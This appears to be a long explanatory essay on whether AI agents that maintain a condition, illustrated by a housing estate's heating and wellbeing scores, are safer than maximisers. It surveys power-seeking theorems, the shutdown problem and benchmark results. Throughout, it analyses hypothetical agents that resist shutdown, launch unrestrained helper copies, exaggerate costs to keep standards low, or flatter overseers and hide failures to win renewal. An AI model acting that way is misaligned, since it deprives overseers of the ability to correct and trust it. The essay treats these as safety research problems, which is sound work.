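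Several readers of the talk doubted that bounded systems would survive alongside unbounded ones. One expected unbounded systems to have a huge advantage, for much the same reason that the most influential people tend to be the most ambitious. Another pointed out that the proposal seems to assume AI systems that already do what their users want. Tang replies that the proposal addresses a different problem, which is how loyal systems with different users can avoid conflict. Tang adds that society can try to make defence easier than attack, so that bounded systems survive.

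### Wellbeing as a condition

No instrument directly measures an estate's "wellbeing". In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) list what contemporary researchers count as flourishing: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. An index turns such a list into a number by scoring each item, weighting the scores and adding them up. Whoever chooses the weights decides how many points for health make up for one point lost on close relationships, and a survey alone can't settle that.

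Interest in giving wellbeing metrics to AI systems grew around 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence and Community Well-being*, Musikanski, Rakova and colleagues (2020) called for a research field that would measure AI's effects on community wellbeing, involve communities in developing AI, and design systems to protect or improve their wellbeing. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) examined two companies that appeared to be using such metrics already. YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction around 2015, and Facebook added wellbeing measures in 2017. Stray suggested that large commercial systems might manage their harmful side effects on communities by monitoring established wellbeing metrics.

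In 2018 Facebook's chief executive said that its services should be good for people's wellbeing, and the company introduced a metric called Meaningful Social Interactions. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that three years later the Facebook Files, press reports based on the company's internal documents, showed that many aspects of social media still harmed users. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a likely mechanism. People want attention and status, so they do more of whatever the algorithm rewards, and the algorithm then adapts to their behaviour. The engineers who choose the metric therefore have little control over the outcome. A metric meant to capture friendship may also reward furious arguments, because they are social interactions too.

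Stray proposed monitoring established measures of wellbeing, so this doesn't refute the proposal. A count of interactions on the platform is a substitute for such a measure, and the company controlled both the count and the system it was used to evaluate. A yearly survey by an independent body would be harder to manipulate, but it might come too late to correct a system that changes every day.

Researchers have since paid more attention to who chooses the measure. *What are you optimizing for?*, by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, found that companies had tackled problems one at a time and had seldom involved users or other affected people. The 2018 example comes from researchers who worked with their own university's community to build feedback on wellbeing into its systems during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest that social media companies could do something similar. *Challenging social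 media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes that each community first agree on principles describing the condition it wants to be in, and that designers then derive the metric from those principles.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to make human flourishing a technical target for AI. They compare most current safety work to the psychology of mental illness, which is necessary but offers little guidance on living well. In their picture, a system trained only to avoid harm wanders around a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They would add *attractors*, patterns of good behaviour towards which the system tends to move. This could mean maintaining a condition, since a system near an attractor returns to it after a disturbance. But they also write of "maximizing human flourishing",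 while warning against AI that treats wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not resolve this tension.

### Two blocks with the same average

Suppose the estate has a north block and a south block with 100 households each, and each block gets a wellbeing score out of 100. If the north block scores 80 and the south block 60, the average is 70. If the scores change to 95 and 45, the average is still 70. An agent told to hold the average at 70 has no reason to prevent this change, although the south block loses 15 points.

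An agent that maintains an average wellbeing score may even have a reason to widen the gap between two blocks. Suppose the north block would score 50 and the south block 40 without any spending. Each £1,000 a month adds 3 points in the north, up to a maximum score of 95, but only 1 point in the south, where the building is older. Scores of 80 and 60 then cost £30,000 a month, while scores of 95 and 45 cost £20,000. Both pairs average 70, so an agent that maintains that average as cheaply as possible will choose the second pair.

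A floor for each block rules this out, but at a price.

| Rule | Monthly cost | North | South | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70, as cheaply as possible | £20,000 | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Floor of 50, then the best average for the money | £20,000 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Highest floor both blocks can share for the money | £20,000 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Floor of 60 and average of at least 70 | £30,000 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

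With £20,000 a month, a floor of 50 raises the south block's score by 5 points and lowers the north block's by 15. Making the scores equal lowers the north block's score much further and reduces the average to 57.5. To set a floor of 60 and keep the average at 70, the landlord would have to spend £30,000 a month. Some people will think that worth the extra money, but a designer who chooses a floor should know how much it will lower other scores or raise spending.

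Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. It gives 69.3 for 80 and 60 but 65.4 for 95 and 45, so it reflects the harm. A gain in the north can still make up for a loss in the south, but the gain has to be larger than the loss.

A block's score is also an average. The south block can score 60 with five households at zero, as long as the other 95 average just over 63. The agent could have a floor for each household, but then a single bereavement might push a household below it, and no budget would quickly fix that. Household floors therefore work better for things the agent can restore, such as heating or contact with a lonely resident, with a deadline for restoring them. Neither kind of floor covers relations between the blocks. Both blocks could score 80 while their residents refused to speak to each other, so anyone who cares about those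 relations has to measure them separately.

### Who sets the level, and who may change it

Vickers placed an organisation's standards on a spectrum, from those an outside body imposes to those the organisation sets itself, with most in between. On the estate, the law might set a minimum temperature while residents decide how much noise is too much.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that users and communities should keep the power to choose what an AI system pursues on their behalf. They distinguish guidance people have consented to from goals that someone else defines or enforces for them, which they consider paternalism even when well meant. An AI could still suggest standards. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people left out objectives they later recognised as important, so suggestions may help. But they also report a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they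 had set themselves than on equally relevant, better-worded goals written by an AI.

"The community decides" doesn't specify how. Tang prefers methods that give extra credit to ideas with support across groups. A simple version, which applies a floor to opinions instead of wellbeing, ranks each proposal by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose one proposal for the estate has the support of 95 households in the north block and 45 in the south, and another has 80 and 60. Both have 70% support overall, but the second wins by 60 to 45 under this method.

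Organisations can meet a standard by lowering it, like the heating agent that decides 16 degrees is warm enough. According to the notes on *The Art of Judgement*, Vickers observed that when an institution is failing, its "levels of acceptability" drop first. If the estate's agent proposed a floor of 45 for the south block, the residents might agree, because people who have lived with damp for years may stop expecting dry walls and rate their flats seven out of ten.

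Lowering a standard can also be sensible. Vickers compared a failing institution to a body in extreme cold, which risks frostbite in the fingers to keep its core warm. After a flood, the estate's agent should probably neglect the gardens to look after the people. But the residents could require that somebody other than the agent propose any lower standard, and that it expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. That way, an emergency standard doesn't become permanent just because everyone has got used to it.

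### Does maintaining protect an unjust status quo?

An agent that keeps things as they are will also preserve injustices. If the south block has always scored 45, an agent told to keep each block near its usual level will restore it to 45 after every setback. It may also treat protest as a disturbance. A rent strike worsens relations between the tenants and the landlord, at least for a time, so an agent that maintains good relations has a reason to calm the tenants down.

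One reply is that the agent can maintain a condition different from the present one. A floor of 60, for example, requires it to start improving the south block on its first day. This answers the objection under the formal definition of maintaining, but someone has to choose the floor, and the people who benefit from the present arrangement may have more say in that choice.

A second reply comes from Vickers's model, in which people revise their standards as they go. Tang's own history supports this reply. In 2014 the Sunflower Movement, which Tang joined, occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks to protest a trade deal with Beijing, and the methods of deliberation described above grew out of that protest. An agent tasked with keeping parliament running smoothly would have counted the occupation as a failure. So a steward should at least leave room for people to disrupt the condition it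 maintains, and ask whether the standard is wrong before trying to restore order.

But methods that look for agreement can also protect privilege. Suppose a proposal to move repair money from the north block to the south is supported by 90 of 100 southern households but only 20 of 100 northern ones. It would pass an ordinary vote with 55%. Under the rule that ranks proposals by their least supportive group, it scores 20 and will probably lose to something milder. Checkland's accommodations carry a similar risk, because the weaker side may accept a poor settlement when it expects nothing better. Green's work in social care tries to correct for this by including care users, whose voices policymakers and providers often drown out, but including them does not by itself give them power over the budget.

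Tang seems to accept that care is not enough on its own, and cites Tronto's view that care works as a political ideal only where democratic institutions already guarantee rights and justice. This is probably the best answer available. It means a community's AI steward needs some standards, such as equal access to repairs, that the majority can't trade away and that don't depend on keeping everyone on good terms.

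### Does improving bring back maximisation?

An agent required to raise the south block from 45 to 60 would be maximising again if it also got credit for each further point, and would then have an incentive to favour whichever block is cheaper to improve. A floor that rises automatically has much the same result. On the figures above, keeping both blocks at 60 or more costs about £23,300 a month. If the floor rises by one point a year, meeting it costs £50,000 a month after twenty years, and in the thirty-sixth year it passes 95, which the north block can't exceed at any price.

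In his Open University interview, Vickers said that no element of a system can keep changing in one direction without limiting itself, reversing or bringing down the whole system. He was probably right that the world eventually imposes a limit, but this doesn't make a maximiser safe, because it may discover the limit only after exceeding it.

Tang proposes building stewards for "enough", with limits on each one's resources and lifetime. These limits restrict what a steward can do without changing its goal. On the figures above, an agent that maximises the average score with a budget capped at £20,000 a month still ends up with scores of 95 and 45, so the cap doesn't protect the south block.

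A better reply is to let people raise the standard in steps. The agent keeps both blocks at 60 or above, and each year the residents decide whether to ask for 62. The estate can keep improving for decades without the agent having a reason to push beyond the current floor. This works only if the agent gains nothing from influencing the decision. An agent that earns credit for meeting its floor has an incentive to keep the floor low, so it might exaggerate the cost of 62 or tell residents that no further improvement is possible. The residents would need cost estimates from someone other than the agent.

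## Power-seeking and shutdown when the task is to maintain

An agent that exaggerates the cost of a higher standard does limited harm, because people can get a second estimate or switch the agent off. An agent that took control of the budget or stopped people from switching it off would be far more dangerous. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to do such things whatever their aims, because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost anything. They call this *instrumental convergence*. An agent that maintains a condition might seem to be an exception, since it has nothing more to achieve once the condition is true.

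### The case for "enough"

Roland Pihlakas, who develops tests for AI agents that aim to maintain conditions, has argued in detail that such agents are safer. He models them on homeostasis in living things, where too much is as harmful as too little. A homeostatic agent therefore has a level that is enough for each aim and actively avoids exceeding it, unlike an agent that maximises paperclips.

A homeostatic agent also has to meet several aims at once. If its reward penalises the square of each deviation, badly neglecting one aim brings a larger penalty than falling slightly short on a few. Suppose the flats on a housing estate are 1 degree too cold, and the only quick fix is building work at night that would raise noise 3 units above its set point. The work would remove a penalty of 1 and add a penalty of 9, so the agent looks for a quieter fix.

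Once all its aims are close to their set points, the agent rests instead of looking for further improvements. Pihlakas expects this to limit the damage from mistakes, so that they might hurt individuals but are less likely to affect whole nations. He also expects the agent to have less reason to resist interruption than a maximiser, which loses output whenever it is off. He would limit safety measures too, because an agent with an unlimited aim of being harmless might use all its resources to check that it had never harmed anyone.

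Another defender of condition-maintaining agents points out that people can predict when one will turn against them. A thirsty agent is dangerous to anyone who stands between it and water, whereas a maximiser might cooperate for decades and then betray its partners for a tiny gain. A critic replies that predictable agents are also easy to exploit, because anyone who can tamper with the signals they regulate can steer them.

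The aims limit one another only if the designer has listed the right ones. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, quotes Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective leaves out some variables will often set those variables to extreme values. If the estate agent has set points for warmth, noise and spending but none for privacy, it has no reason to avoid putting a camera on every landing.

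### Certainty has no set point

Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and the bin contains 100. The agent doesn't want another paperclip, but the set point doesn't limit how sure it wants to be that the bin contains 100 and will go on containing them. It can count the paperclips again in case it made a mistake, put a lock on the bin, and hire someone to guard it, because each step makes that outcome slightly more likely.

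Soares makes this argument with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* to fill a cauldron. The broom's score could be 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so extra water would earn nothing. But if the broom maximises its expected score and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will still use any spare resources to reduce the remaining doubt. It might keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak. If it expects a lower score when Mickey stops it, it also has a reason to prevent him from stopping it.

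A full cauldron is an end state, and the problem can be worse when the task is to maintain a condition. Suppose an agent has a 0.99 chance each year of keeping a condition within its tolerance band, and protection such as guards and spare generators would raise this to 0.999. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without a lapse is 0.99ⁿ without the protection and 0.999ⁿ with it.

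| Period | Without protection | With protection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 10 years | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.086 |
| 100 years | 0.366 | 0.905 | 0.539 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Protection is worth about sixty times as much over a century as over a year. Over a thousand years it is worth less than over a century, but only because even the protected agent will probably fail, which gives it a reason to look for stronger protection. A robot that has delivered a parcel gains nothing from protecting it afterwards, though it may check the number on the door to be sure that it has finished.

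These figures assume that a single lapse makes the whole task a failure. If the agent can repair each lapse before the next year and its score is the number of good years, protection raises the expected score over a century from 99 to 99.9, only about 0.9%. If the first lapse is permanent, the expected number of good years rises from 62.8 to 95.1. The agent's main incentive is therefore to prevent failures it could not repair. Unlike a boiler breakdown, permanent shutdown is such a failure, because the agent can't repair anything afterward. So an agent that tolerates ordinary lapses may still have a strong reason to resist shutdown.

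The incentive is also stronger when the agent discounts the future less. If the first lapse is permanent and the task has no end, protection raises the agent's expected total reward by 9% with a discount factor of 0.9 a year and by 83% with a factor of 0.99.

One critic posed a dilemma for the argument. If a homeostatic agent tries to make future lapses less likely, it is effectively a maximiser, and if it doesn't, it can't plan well enough to be powerful. The defender replied that an agent could reduce any risk above some threshold without trying to minimise it. Such an agent managing an estate would replace a boiler with a 5% chance of failing this winter and ignore one with a 0.1% chance. This seems to avoid the dilemma, but it relies on a threshold for risk, which a set point for temperature does not supply.

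### A helper without the restraint

A designer could discourage an agent from fortifying its bin by making the agent dislike effort. In a comment on Pihlakas's argument, another AI safety researcher imagined an agent that mildly dislikes every thought and action. Such an agent wouldn't build a fortress for a tiny gain in certainty, but it could rent a server, copy its own code onto it, and remove the dislike of effort from the copy. The copy would then work tirelessly to protect the 100 paperclips, with little effort from the original.

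Suppose a century without a lapse is worth 100 points to an agent, so that the protection in the table is worth about 54. The agent won't build the protection itself if that takes 60 points of effort, but it will launch a helper to build it if that takes only 1 point. Giving the agent other things to do doesn't solve this, because it can do them while the helper works.

Pihlakas made several replies, some of which assume more than others. He said that he considers homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for safety, which requires no new assumption but concedes that a homeostatic agent could still be dangerous. He also denied that the helper has almost no downside for the agent, since its work might upset the agent's other aims, and the agent might consider this before launching it. This follows from the agent having several aims, but only if those aims cover whatever damage the helper does.

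His point that the agent would be legally responsible for its helper assumes either that somebody can catch and punish the agent or that one of its aims is to obey the law. He also said that a properly constructed helper would understand diminishing returns and stop building walls. But the agent constructs the helper, and in the scenario the objection describes, it gains by leaving such limits out. His reply that homeostasis is different from laziness is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because the helper also aims for exactly 100 paperclips and only tries to be more certain of having them.

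Perhaps his best reply is that nobody needs the paperclips to stay in the bin. Someone presumably ordered them and will take them away, so the agent need not protect them forever. This is sensible, but it replaces the condition the agent has to maintain with an end-state goal. The same can't be done for an agent that has to keep 200 households warm.

A designer can instead require that any sub-agents or successors an agent creates respect shutdown commands, as Nayebi (2025) does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi proves a guarantee that extends to agents that create other agents. When the agent's learned values and planning are imperfect, the guarantee limits the probability of a violation but does not reduce it to zero.

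### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove that power is useful for most aims. They studied mathematical worlds with finitely many states, in which agents follow optimal policies. They defined an agent's power in a state as roughly the average reward it could expect from then on, across a range of possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers.

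Here, "most" reward functions means most of the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will go to the state with a reward of 4. Only six of the 24 ways to assign the rewards give the 4 to shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases.

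Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this sort for agents that maximise average reward. If such an agent can stay in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three quarters for the original paper's example, which has four states where the agent can stay. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

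These results matter for maintenance because long-run average reward is a natural way to score how well an agent maintains a condition with no end date. For agents that discount the future, Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal at any discount factor, but only for worlds with stricter symmetries. They conjectured that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. A designer who wants an agent to give much weight to next winter will need a discount factor close to 1.

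The theorems count reassignments of rewards, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose the operator of a water tank gets a reward whenever the level is acceptable, and somebody else will keep it acceptable after the operator is shut down. If the reward function also counts steps after the shutdown, shutdown is as good as any other outcome, so the operator has no reason to avoid it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) calls the missing assumptions about designers "designer neutrality". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

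The theorems also apply only to optimal policies in worlds the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to trained agents, but they did not prove this. They also did not show when agents with more power, by which they mean the ability to achieve more goals, take power away from people.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and, most strongly, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

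This supports Pihlakas's view that several aims restrain one another, but this again depends on which aims they are. Thorstad hopes AI systems will have the right ones, partly because language models show good moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused for sensible reasons. That is weak evidence of how an agent would act over a long task, since an agent can answer such a question correctly and still act badly.

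Thorstad's criticism of designer neutrality is less damaging to the argument from certainty, which doesn't involve a random reward function. A designer might reasonably ask an agent to keep an estate warm for a century, and that request already makes protection valuable. Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's result that, if we assume little about designers, agents tend to favour keeping their options, keeping their current aims and leaving less of the future to chance. An agent that guards its bin of paperclips leaves less to chance, though a good lock may be all the protection it needs.

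### Small in space, long in time

Richard Ngo has argued that the usefulness of power makes an agent dangerous only if its goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and it would pursue power even when this led to extreme outcomes. By scale he means how much the agent's choices depend on effects far away or far in the future. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep one room at 20°C for the next hour would gain little from controlling a power station.

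An agent may have to maintain a condition in a small area for a long time. Keeping a housing estate warm for a century, for example, depends on gas supplies, the landlord's finances and government policy. Distant events therefore matter to an agent with a purely local aim if the aim lasts long enough. A designer judging whether an aim is small enough to be safe needs to consider its duration as well as its area.

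A designer may also lack full control over the scale of an agent's aims. Ngo points out that training takes place in small environments, but the resulting aims may generalise to larger ones. Humans evolved in limited surroundings, and some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. An agent trained to keep a few simulated flats warm for a month might learn to care about warm homes in general.

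### Switching off a maintainer

Pihlakas's claim about interruption is most convincing for short pauses. If the weather is mild and every flat is warm, the agent managing the estate loses little by being off for an afternoon. It also loses nothing if the landlord replaces it with an equally good agent, as long as the original agent cares about the flats and not about looking after them itself.

People are most likely to want to switch an agent off when they disagree with it about the condition it should maintain. Suppose an agent cares only about keeping a block of flats at 20 degrees. If the landlord wants to save money by letting the flats fall to 16, the agent has a strong reason to stop the landlord from switching it off. It would have the same reason if its designer had set the target at 25 degrees by mistake and someone wanted to fix the error. Such an agent accepts interruptions that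 don't affect the condition but may resist those meant to correct the condition.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a setback for an agent whatever its goal, but notes that override can instead be useful to an agent that does not treat its goal as settled. An estate agent that is unsure about the right temperature could take the landlord's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has the temperature wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an earlier result, called the off-switch game, shows that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that is. How to give an agent that aim remains an open problem.

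Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, and that don't try to prevent or cause the pressing. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Thornley's theorems show that agents satisfying seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause it, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent that maintains a condition could have either incentive. For example, an agent that is penalized for every cold day, and receives no penalty or reward once it is off, may have an incentive to get the button pressed before a long winter.

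*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. The winter case is different because the agent would leave when the residents need it most.

Soares describes an attempt to solve the problem by changing the score. When the button is on, the broom is scored on being suspended instead of on filling the cauldron. If one score is easier to get than the other, the broom has an incentive to influence whether Mickey presses the button. The designer can remove this incentive by making the two expected scores equal, but Soares explains that the broom then acts as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it is willing to build helpers that ignore it.

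*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. While the AI isn't capable enough to shut itself down, its best option is to pursue another objective its designers have given it. If it becomes capable enough, it shuts itself down. Conitzer recognises that the method matters too, since the AI should not shut itself down by destroying the world. An agent managing an estate would stop work if it became capable enough to shut itself down, so somebody would need to be ready to take over the heating.

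### Remedies and the premises they remove

The argument that a maintainer will seek power relies on several premises, and a designer can try to remove any of them.

| Remedy | Premise it removes | How the incentive can return |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs | Extra certainty costs almost nothing | A helper does the work |
| Satisficing | More certainty is always better | The threshold covers a long period |
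| Wide tolerance | There is a lot of risk left to remove | Shutdown would still end the maintenance |
| Narrow scope | Power elsewhere would help | The condition depends on the outside world |
| Expiring mandate | Later years count | The agent values renewal |

The objection about helpers would not apply to *Effort costs* if the agent had to count its helpers' effort as its own. A designer could count all the electricity and computing used by anything the agent sets up as part of the agent's effort. The designer would need some way to trace what the agent has set up, which may be difficult if the agent benefits from hiding it.

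*Satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term, means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose an agent accepts any option that gives it at least a 90% chance of avoiding a lapse. Over one year, it doesn't need the protection in the earlier example, because its chance is already 99%. Over a century, its chance is only 36.6% without protection and 90.5% with it. A satisficer with a long enough task can therefore seek the same protection as a maximiser.

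A satisficer might also turn itself into a maximiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that this may be the easiest way for it to reach its threshold. In an example from the comments, Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets 8 if she loses. If she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is only 8.5. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. Other commenters point out that she could decide in advance to turn down the 9 without rewriting herself. But she would then still behave like a maximiser in this game.

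Another commenter suggests giving the agent a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this score would not turn itself into a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many. This is close to Pihlakas's idea of "enough". The post's author replies that such an agent is just a maximiser with a limited utility function. If the score depends on the actual number of paperclips, the agent still gains from being surer that the number is in range.

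Satisficing also doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent will choose. Building a fortress around the bin would meet the threshold, and so would padlocking it. If the agent must never let its expected score fall below the threshold, it could stop checking the bin, because its estimate can't fall if it never learns anything new.

*Wide tolerance* makes a lapse less likely. Suppose a wider band raises the yearly chance of success to 0.9999, and protection would raise it further to 0.99999. Over a century, the chance of success is about 0.990 without protection and 0.999 with it, so protection gains only 0.009, the same as it gained over one year with the narrower band. But the residents have to put up with a wider range of temperatures, and the wider band doesn't make shutdown less likely.

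*Narrow scope* can limit either what an agent cares about or what it can do. Limiting what it cares about isn't enough on its own, because an agent that cares only about one estate may still find it useful to control the gas supply. Limiting its actions, for instance to adjusting boilers, is more reliable as long as it can't get round the limit, but such an agent can't visit a lonely resident or settle an argument about noise. Soares suggests restricting a system to approved domains that don't include thinking about its own shutdown. Similarly, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests making AI systems more like tools or services than broad autonomous agents, but adds that users might prefer more autonomous agents as AI becomes more reliable, if safety were not a concern.

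An *expiring mandate* ends the agent's task on a fixed date unless people renew it, like the timers on Audrey Tang's proposed stewards. If the mandate lasts a year and the agent gives no weight to anything after that, protection is worth only 0.009 to it, however long the residents want to stay warm. This removes the feature that makes maintaining worse than reaching an end state, and people can still have the condition maintained for as long as they like by renewing the mandate.

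A renewable mandate works only if the agent doesn't care about renewal. Suppose the agent values every year it serves, and the residents have a 90% chance of renewing its mandate each year. It can then expect to serve ten years. If it could raise that chance to 99%, by flattery or by hiding its failures, it could expect to serve a hundred. A renewable mandate could therefore give an agent a reason to manipulate the people meant to control it. Developers who keep and copy the agents that win renewals may also select for such manipulation without meaning to.

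Thornley's 2025 proposal addresses the desire for a longer mandate. As *Corrigibility Transformation* describes it, the agent compares only histories of the same length, so it won't give anything up to make its history longer by avoiding shutdown. The paper objects that this can make the agent perform worse. It also objects that the proposal doesn't fully guarantee that the agent will accept correction, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as certain. The proposal also leaves some of the incentive for protection in place, since an agent comparing two histories that each last a hundred years still prefers the one without a lapse.

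An agent that cares only about the current year will also neglect the next one. It may skip the boiler's service in December, since the boiler will probably last until the agent's mandate ends. The landlord can counter this by having someone else inspect the boiler on the last day and including the result in the agent's score. This gives the agent a reason to leave the boiler in good condition without giving it a reason to be there the following year.

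## How language-model agents perform at maintaining a condition

The safety case for agents that maintain a condition depends on agents keeping something within limits when told to. Few tests of language-model agents check this directly, because most long tests reward agents for finishing a task or accumulating as much of something as possible.

### Keeping two numbers in range

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on four simple tasks. Each model played ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, it received the rules and the full history of states, actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

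| Task | What the agent does | Kind of aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvests from a stock that regrows faster when more is left | Maximise the harvest while maintaining the stock | Both models fell short, in opposite ways |
| One-aim homeostasis | Keeps a randomly drifting level within 10 of a target | Maintain | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two-aim homeostasis | Does the same for two independent levels | Maintain | Both pushed one level far above its range |
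| Balancing | Splits up to 10 units a step between two totals with diminishing returns | Maximise, but evenly | Both tended to put everything into one total |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to identify patterns of failure, so they read the logs by hand and published examples. They give no failure rates for any task, but they also published the raw data, which readers can use to count the failures.

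Failures typically followed a period of success. In one run of two-aim homeostasis, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 steps. It then began adding too much to the second level, which was 227 above its target when the run ended. In another run, it added 15 units to the second level at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at step 99. By then the level was almost 11,000 too high.

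The model was not maximising its reward in that run, or it would have stopped adding to the level much earlier. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but outside the permitted range it lost 10 points for each unit of deviation. At step 99 it earned 325 points and lost more than 100,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of a "runaway optimiser", but also point out that the desired behaviour would have earned the most reward.

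The balancing task went wrong in a similar way. The two totals start at 110 and 120, and each extra unit is worth less as its total grows. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the paper's formula, its harvests earned about 254 points over the whole run, while an even split would have earned about 337. The penalty for imbalance on the last step alone was 460.

In the sustainability task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and GPT-4o mini harvested too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20, then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation until the end. Under the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 units every step without reducing the stock.

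### Why the models drift

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations but don't claim to have established any. One possibility is what they call self-imitation, in which the models copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. The models may also fall back on a habit of maximising. Their training may have added up different rewards in a way that made it acceptable to neglect one. Or a long, repetitive task may shift their internal states towards erratic behaviour, somewhat like fatigue in people.

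The failures began when the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, was far from full, so a full window did not cause them. The models usually began well, so they seem to have understood the tasks.

Self-imitation fits the published examples best. In a balancing run, GPT-4o mini shifted its split by one unit a step, from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10, where it stayed for the remaining 95 steps. In its unbalanced run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began at step 5 to shift its split by one unit a step towards the smaller total, which was sensible. After step 7 the totals were almost equal, at 149 and 151, but the model kept shifting in the same direction, giving the first total 9 units a step and then all 10. Self-imitation can also explain why GPT-4o mini harvested too little in the sustainability task, which a habit of maximising cannot explain.

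The design of the homeostasis tasks also makes repetition look like maximising. The agent can raise a level but not lower it. In the one-aim task the level falls on its own by an average of only 1 unit a step, so an agent that keeps adding 5 for no reason will drive it steadily upwards. Correcting an overshoot of 200 would then take about 200 steps of doing nothing. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, the paper's blog version by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models usually do not recover once they have flipped into this runaway behaviour. That is worrying when the model keeps adding, but even a model that stopped adding after such an overshoot could not have returned to range before the run ended.

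However, self-imitation alone does not explain why the models could maintain one level but not two, because the history of a one-aim run contains just as many past actions to copy. Tracking two quantities seems to make the models more likely to stop responding to the state, but the paper does not show why.

The instructions may also have contributed. The prompt tells the model to "optimise for the best rewards", but the model receives a reward for consuming and separate penalties for deviating, with no total. It may therefore be unclear how to weigh 5 points of one against 20 of the other. In the balancing task, adding a sentence that recommended balance improved results but did not eliminate the failures. Unclear wording is also unlikely to explain a loss of 100,000 points.

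The setting is also much simpler than real work. The models had to answer with numbers alone, so they could not reason in writing first. An agent with a programming tool could pass the homeostasis tasks by writing a one-line rule that adds whatever is missing and otherwise adds nothing, without having to attend to the task for 100 steps.

### Sharing a fishery

When several agents draw on the same resource, one agent's restraint is not enough to preserve it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. If less than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely.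 Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

Each agent's reward is its own catch, a quantity to maximise, but a run counts as a success only if the agents maintain the resource for 12 months.

The results from 2024 were poor. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude-3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Groups of Llama-3-70B or Claude-3 Haiku agents used up the resource in the first month of every run. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the resource lasted in only 33.3% of runs.

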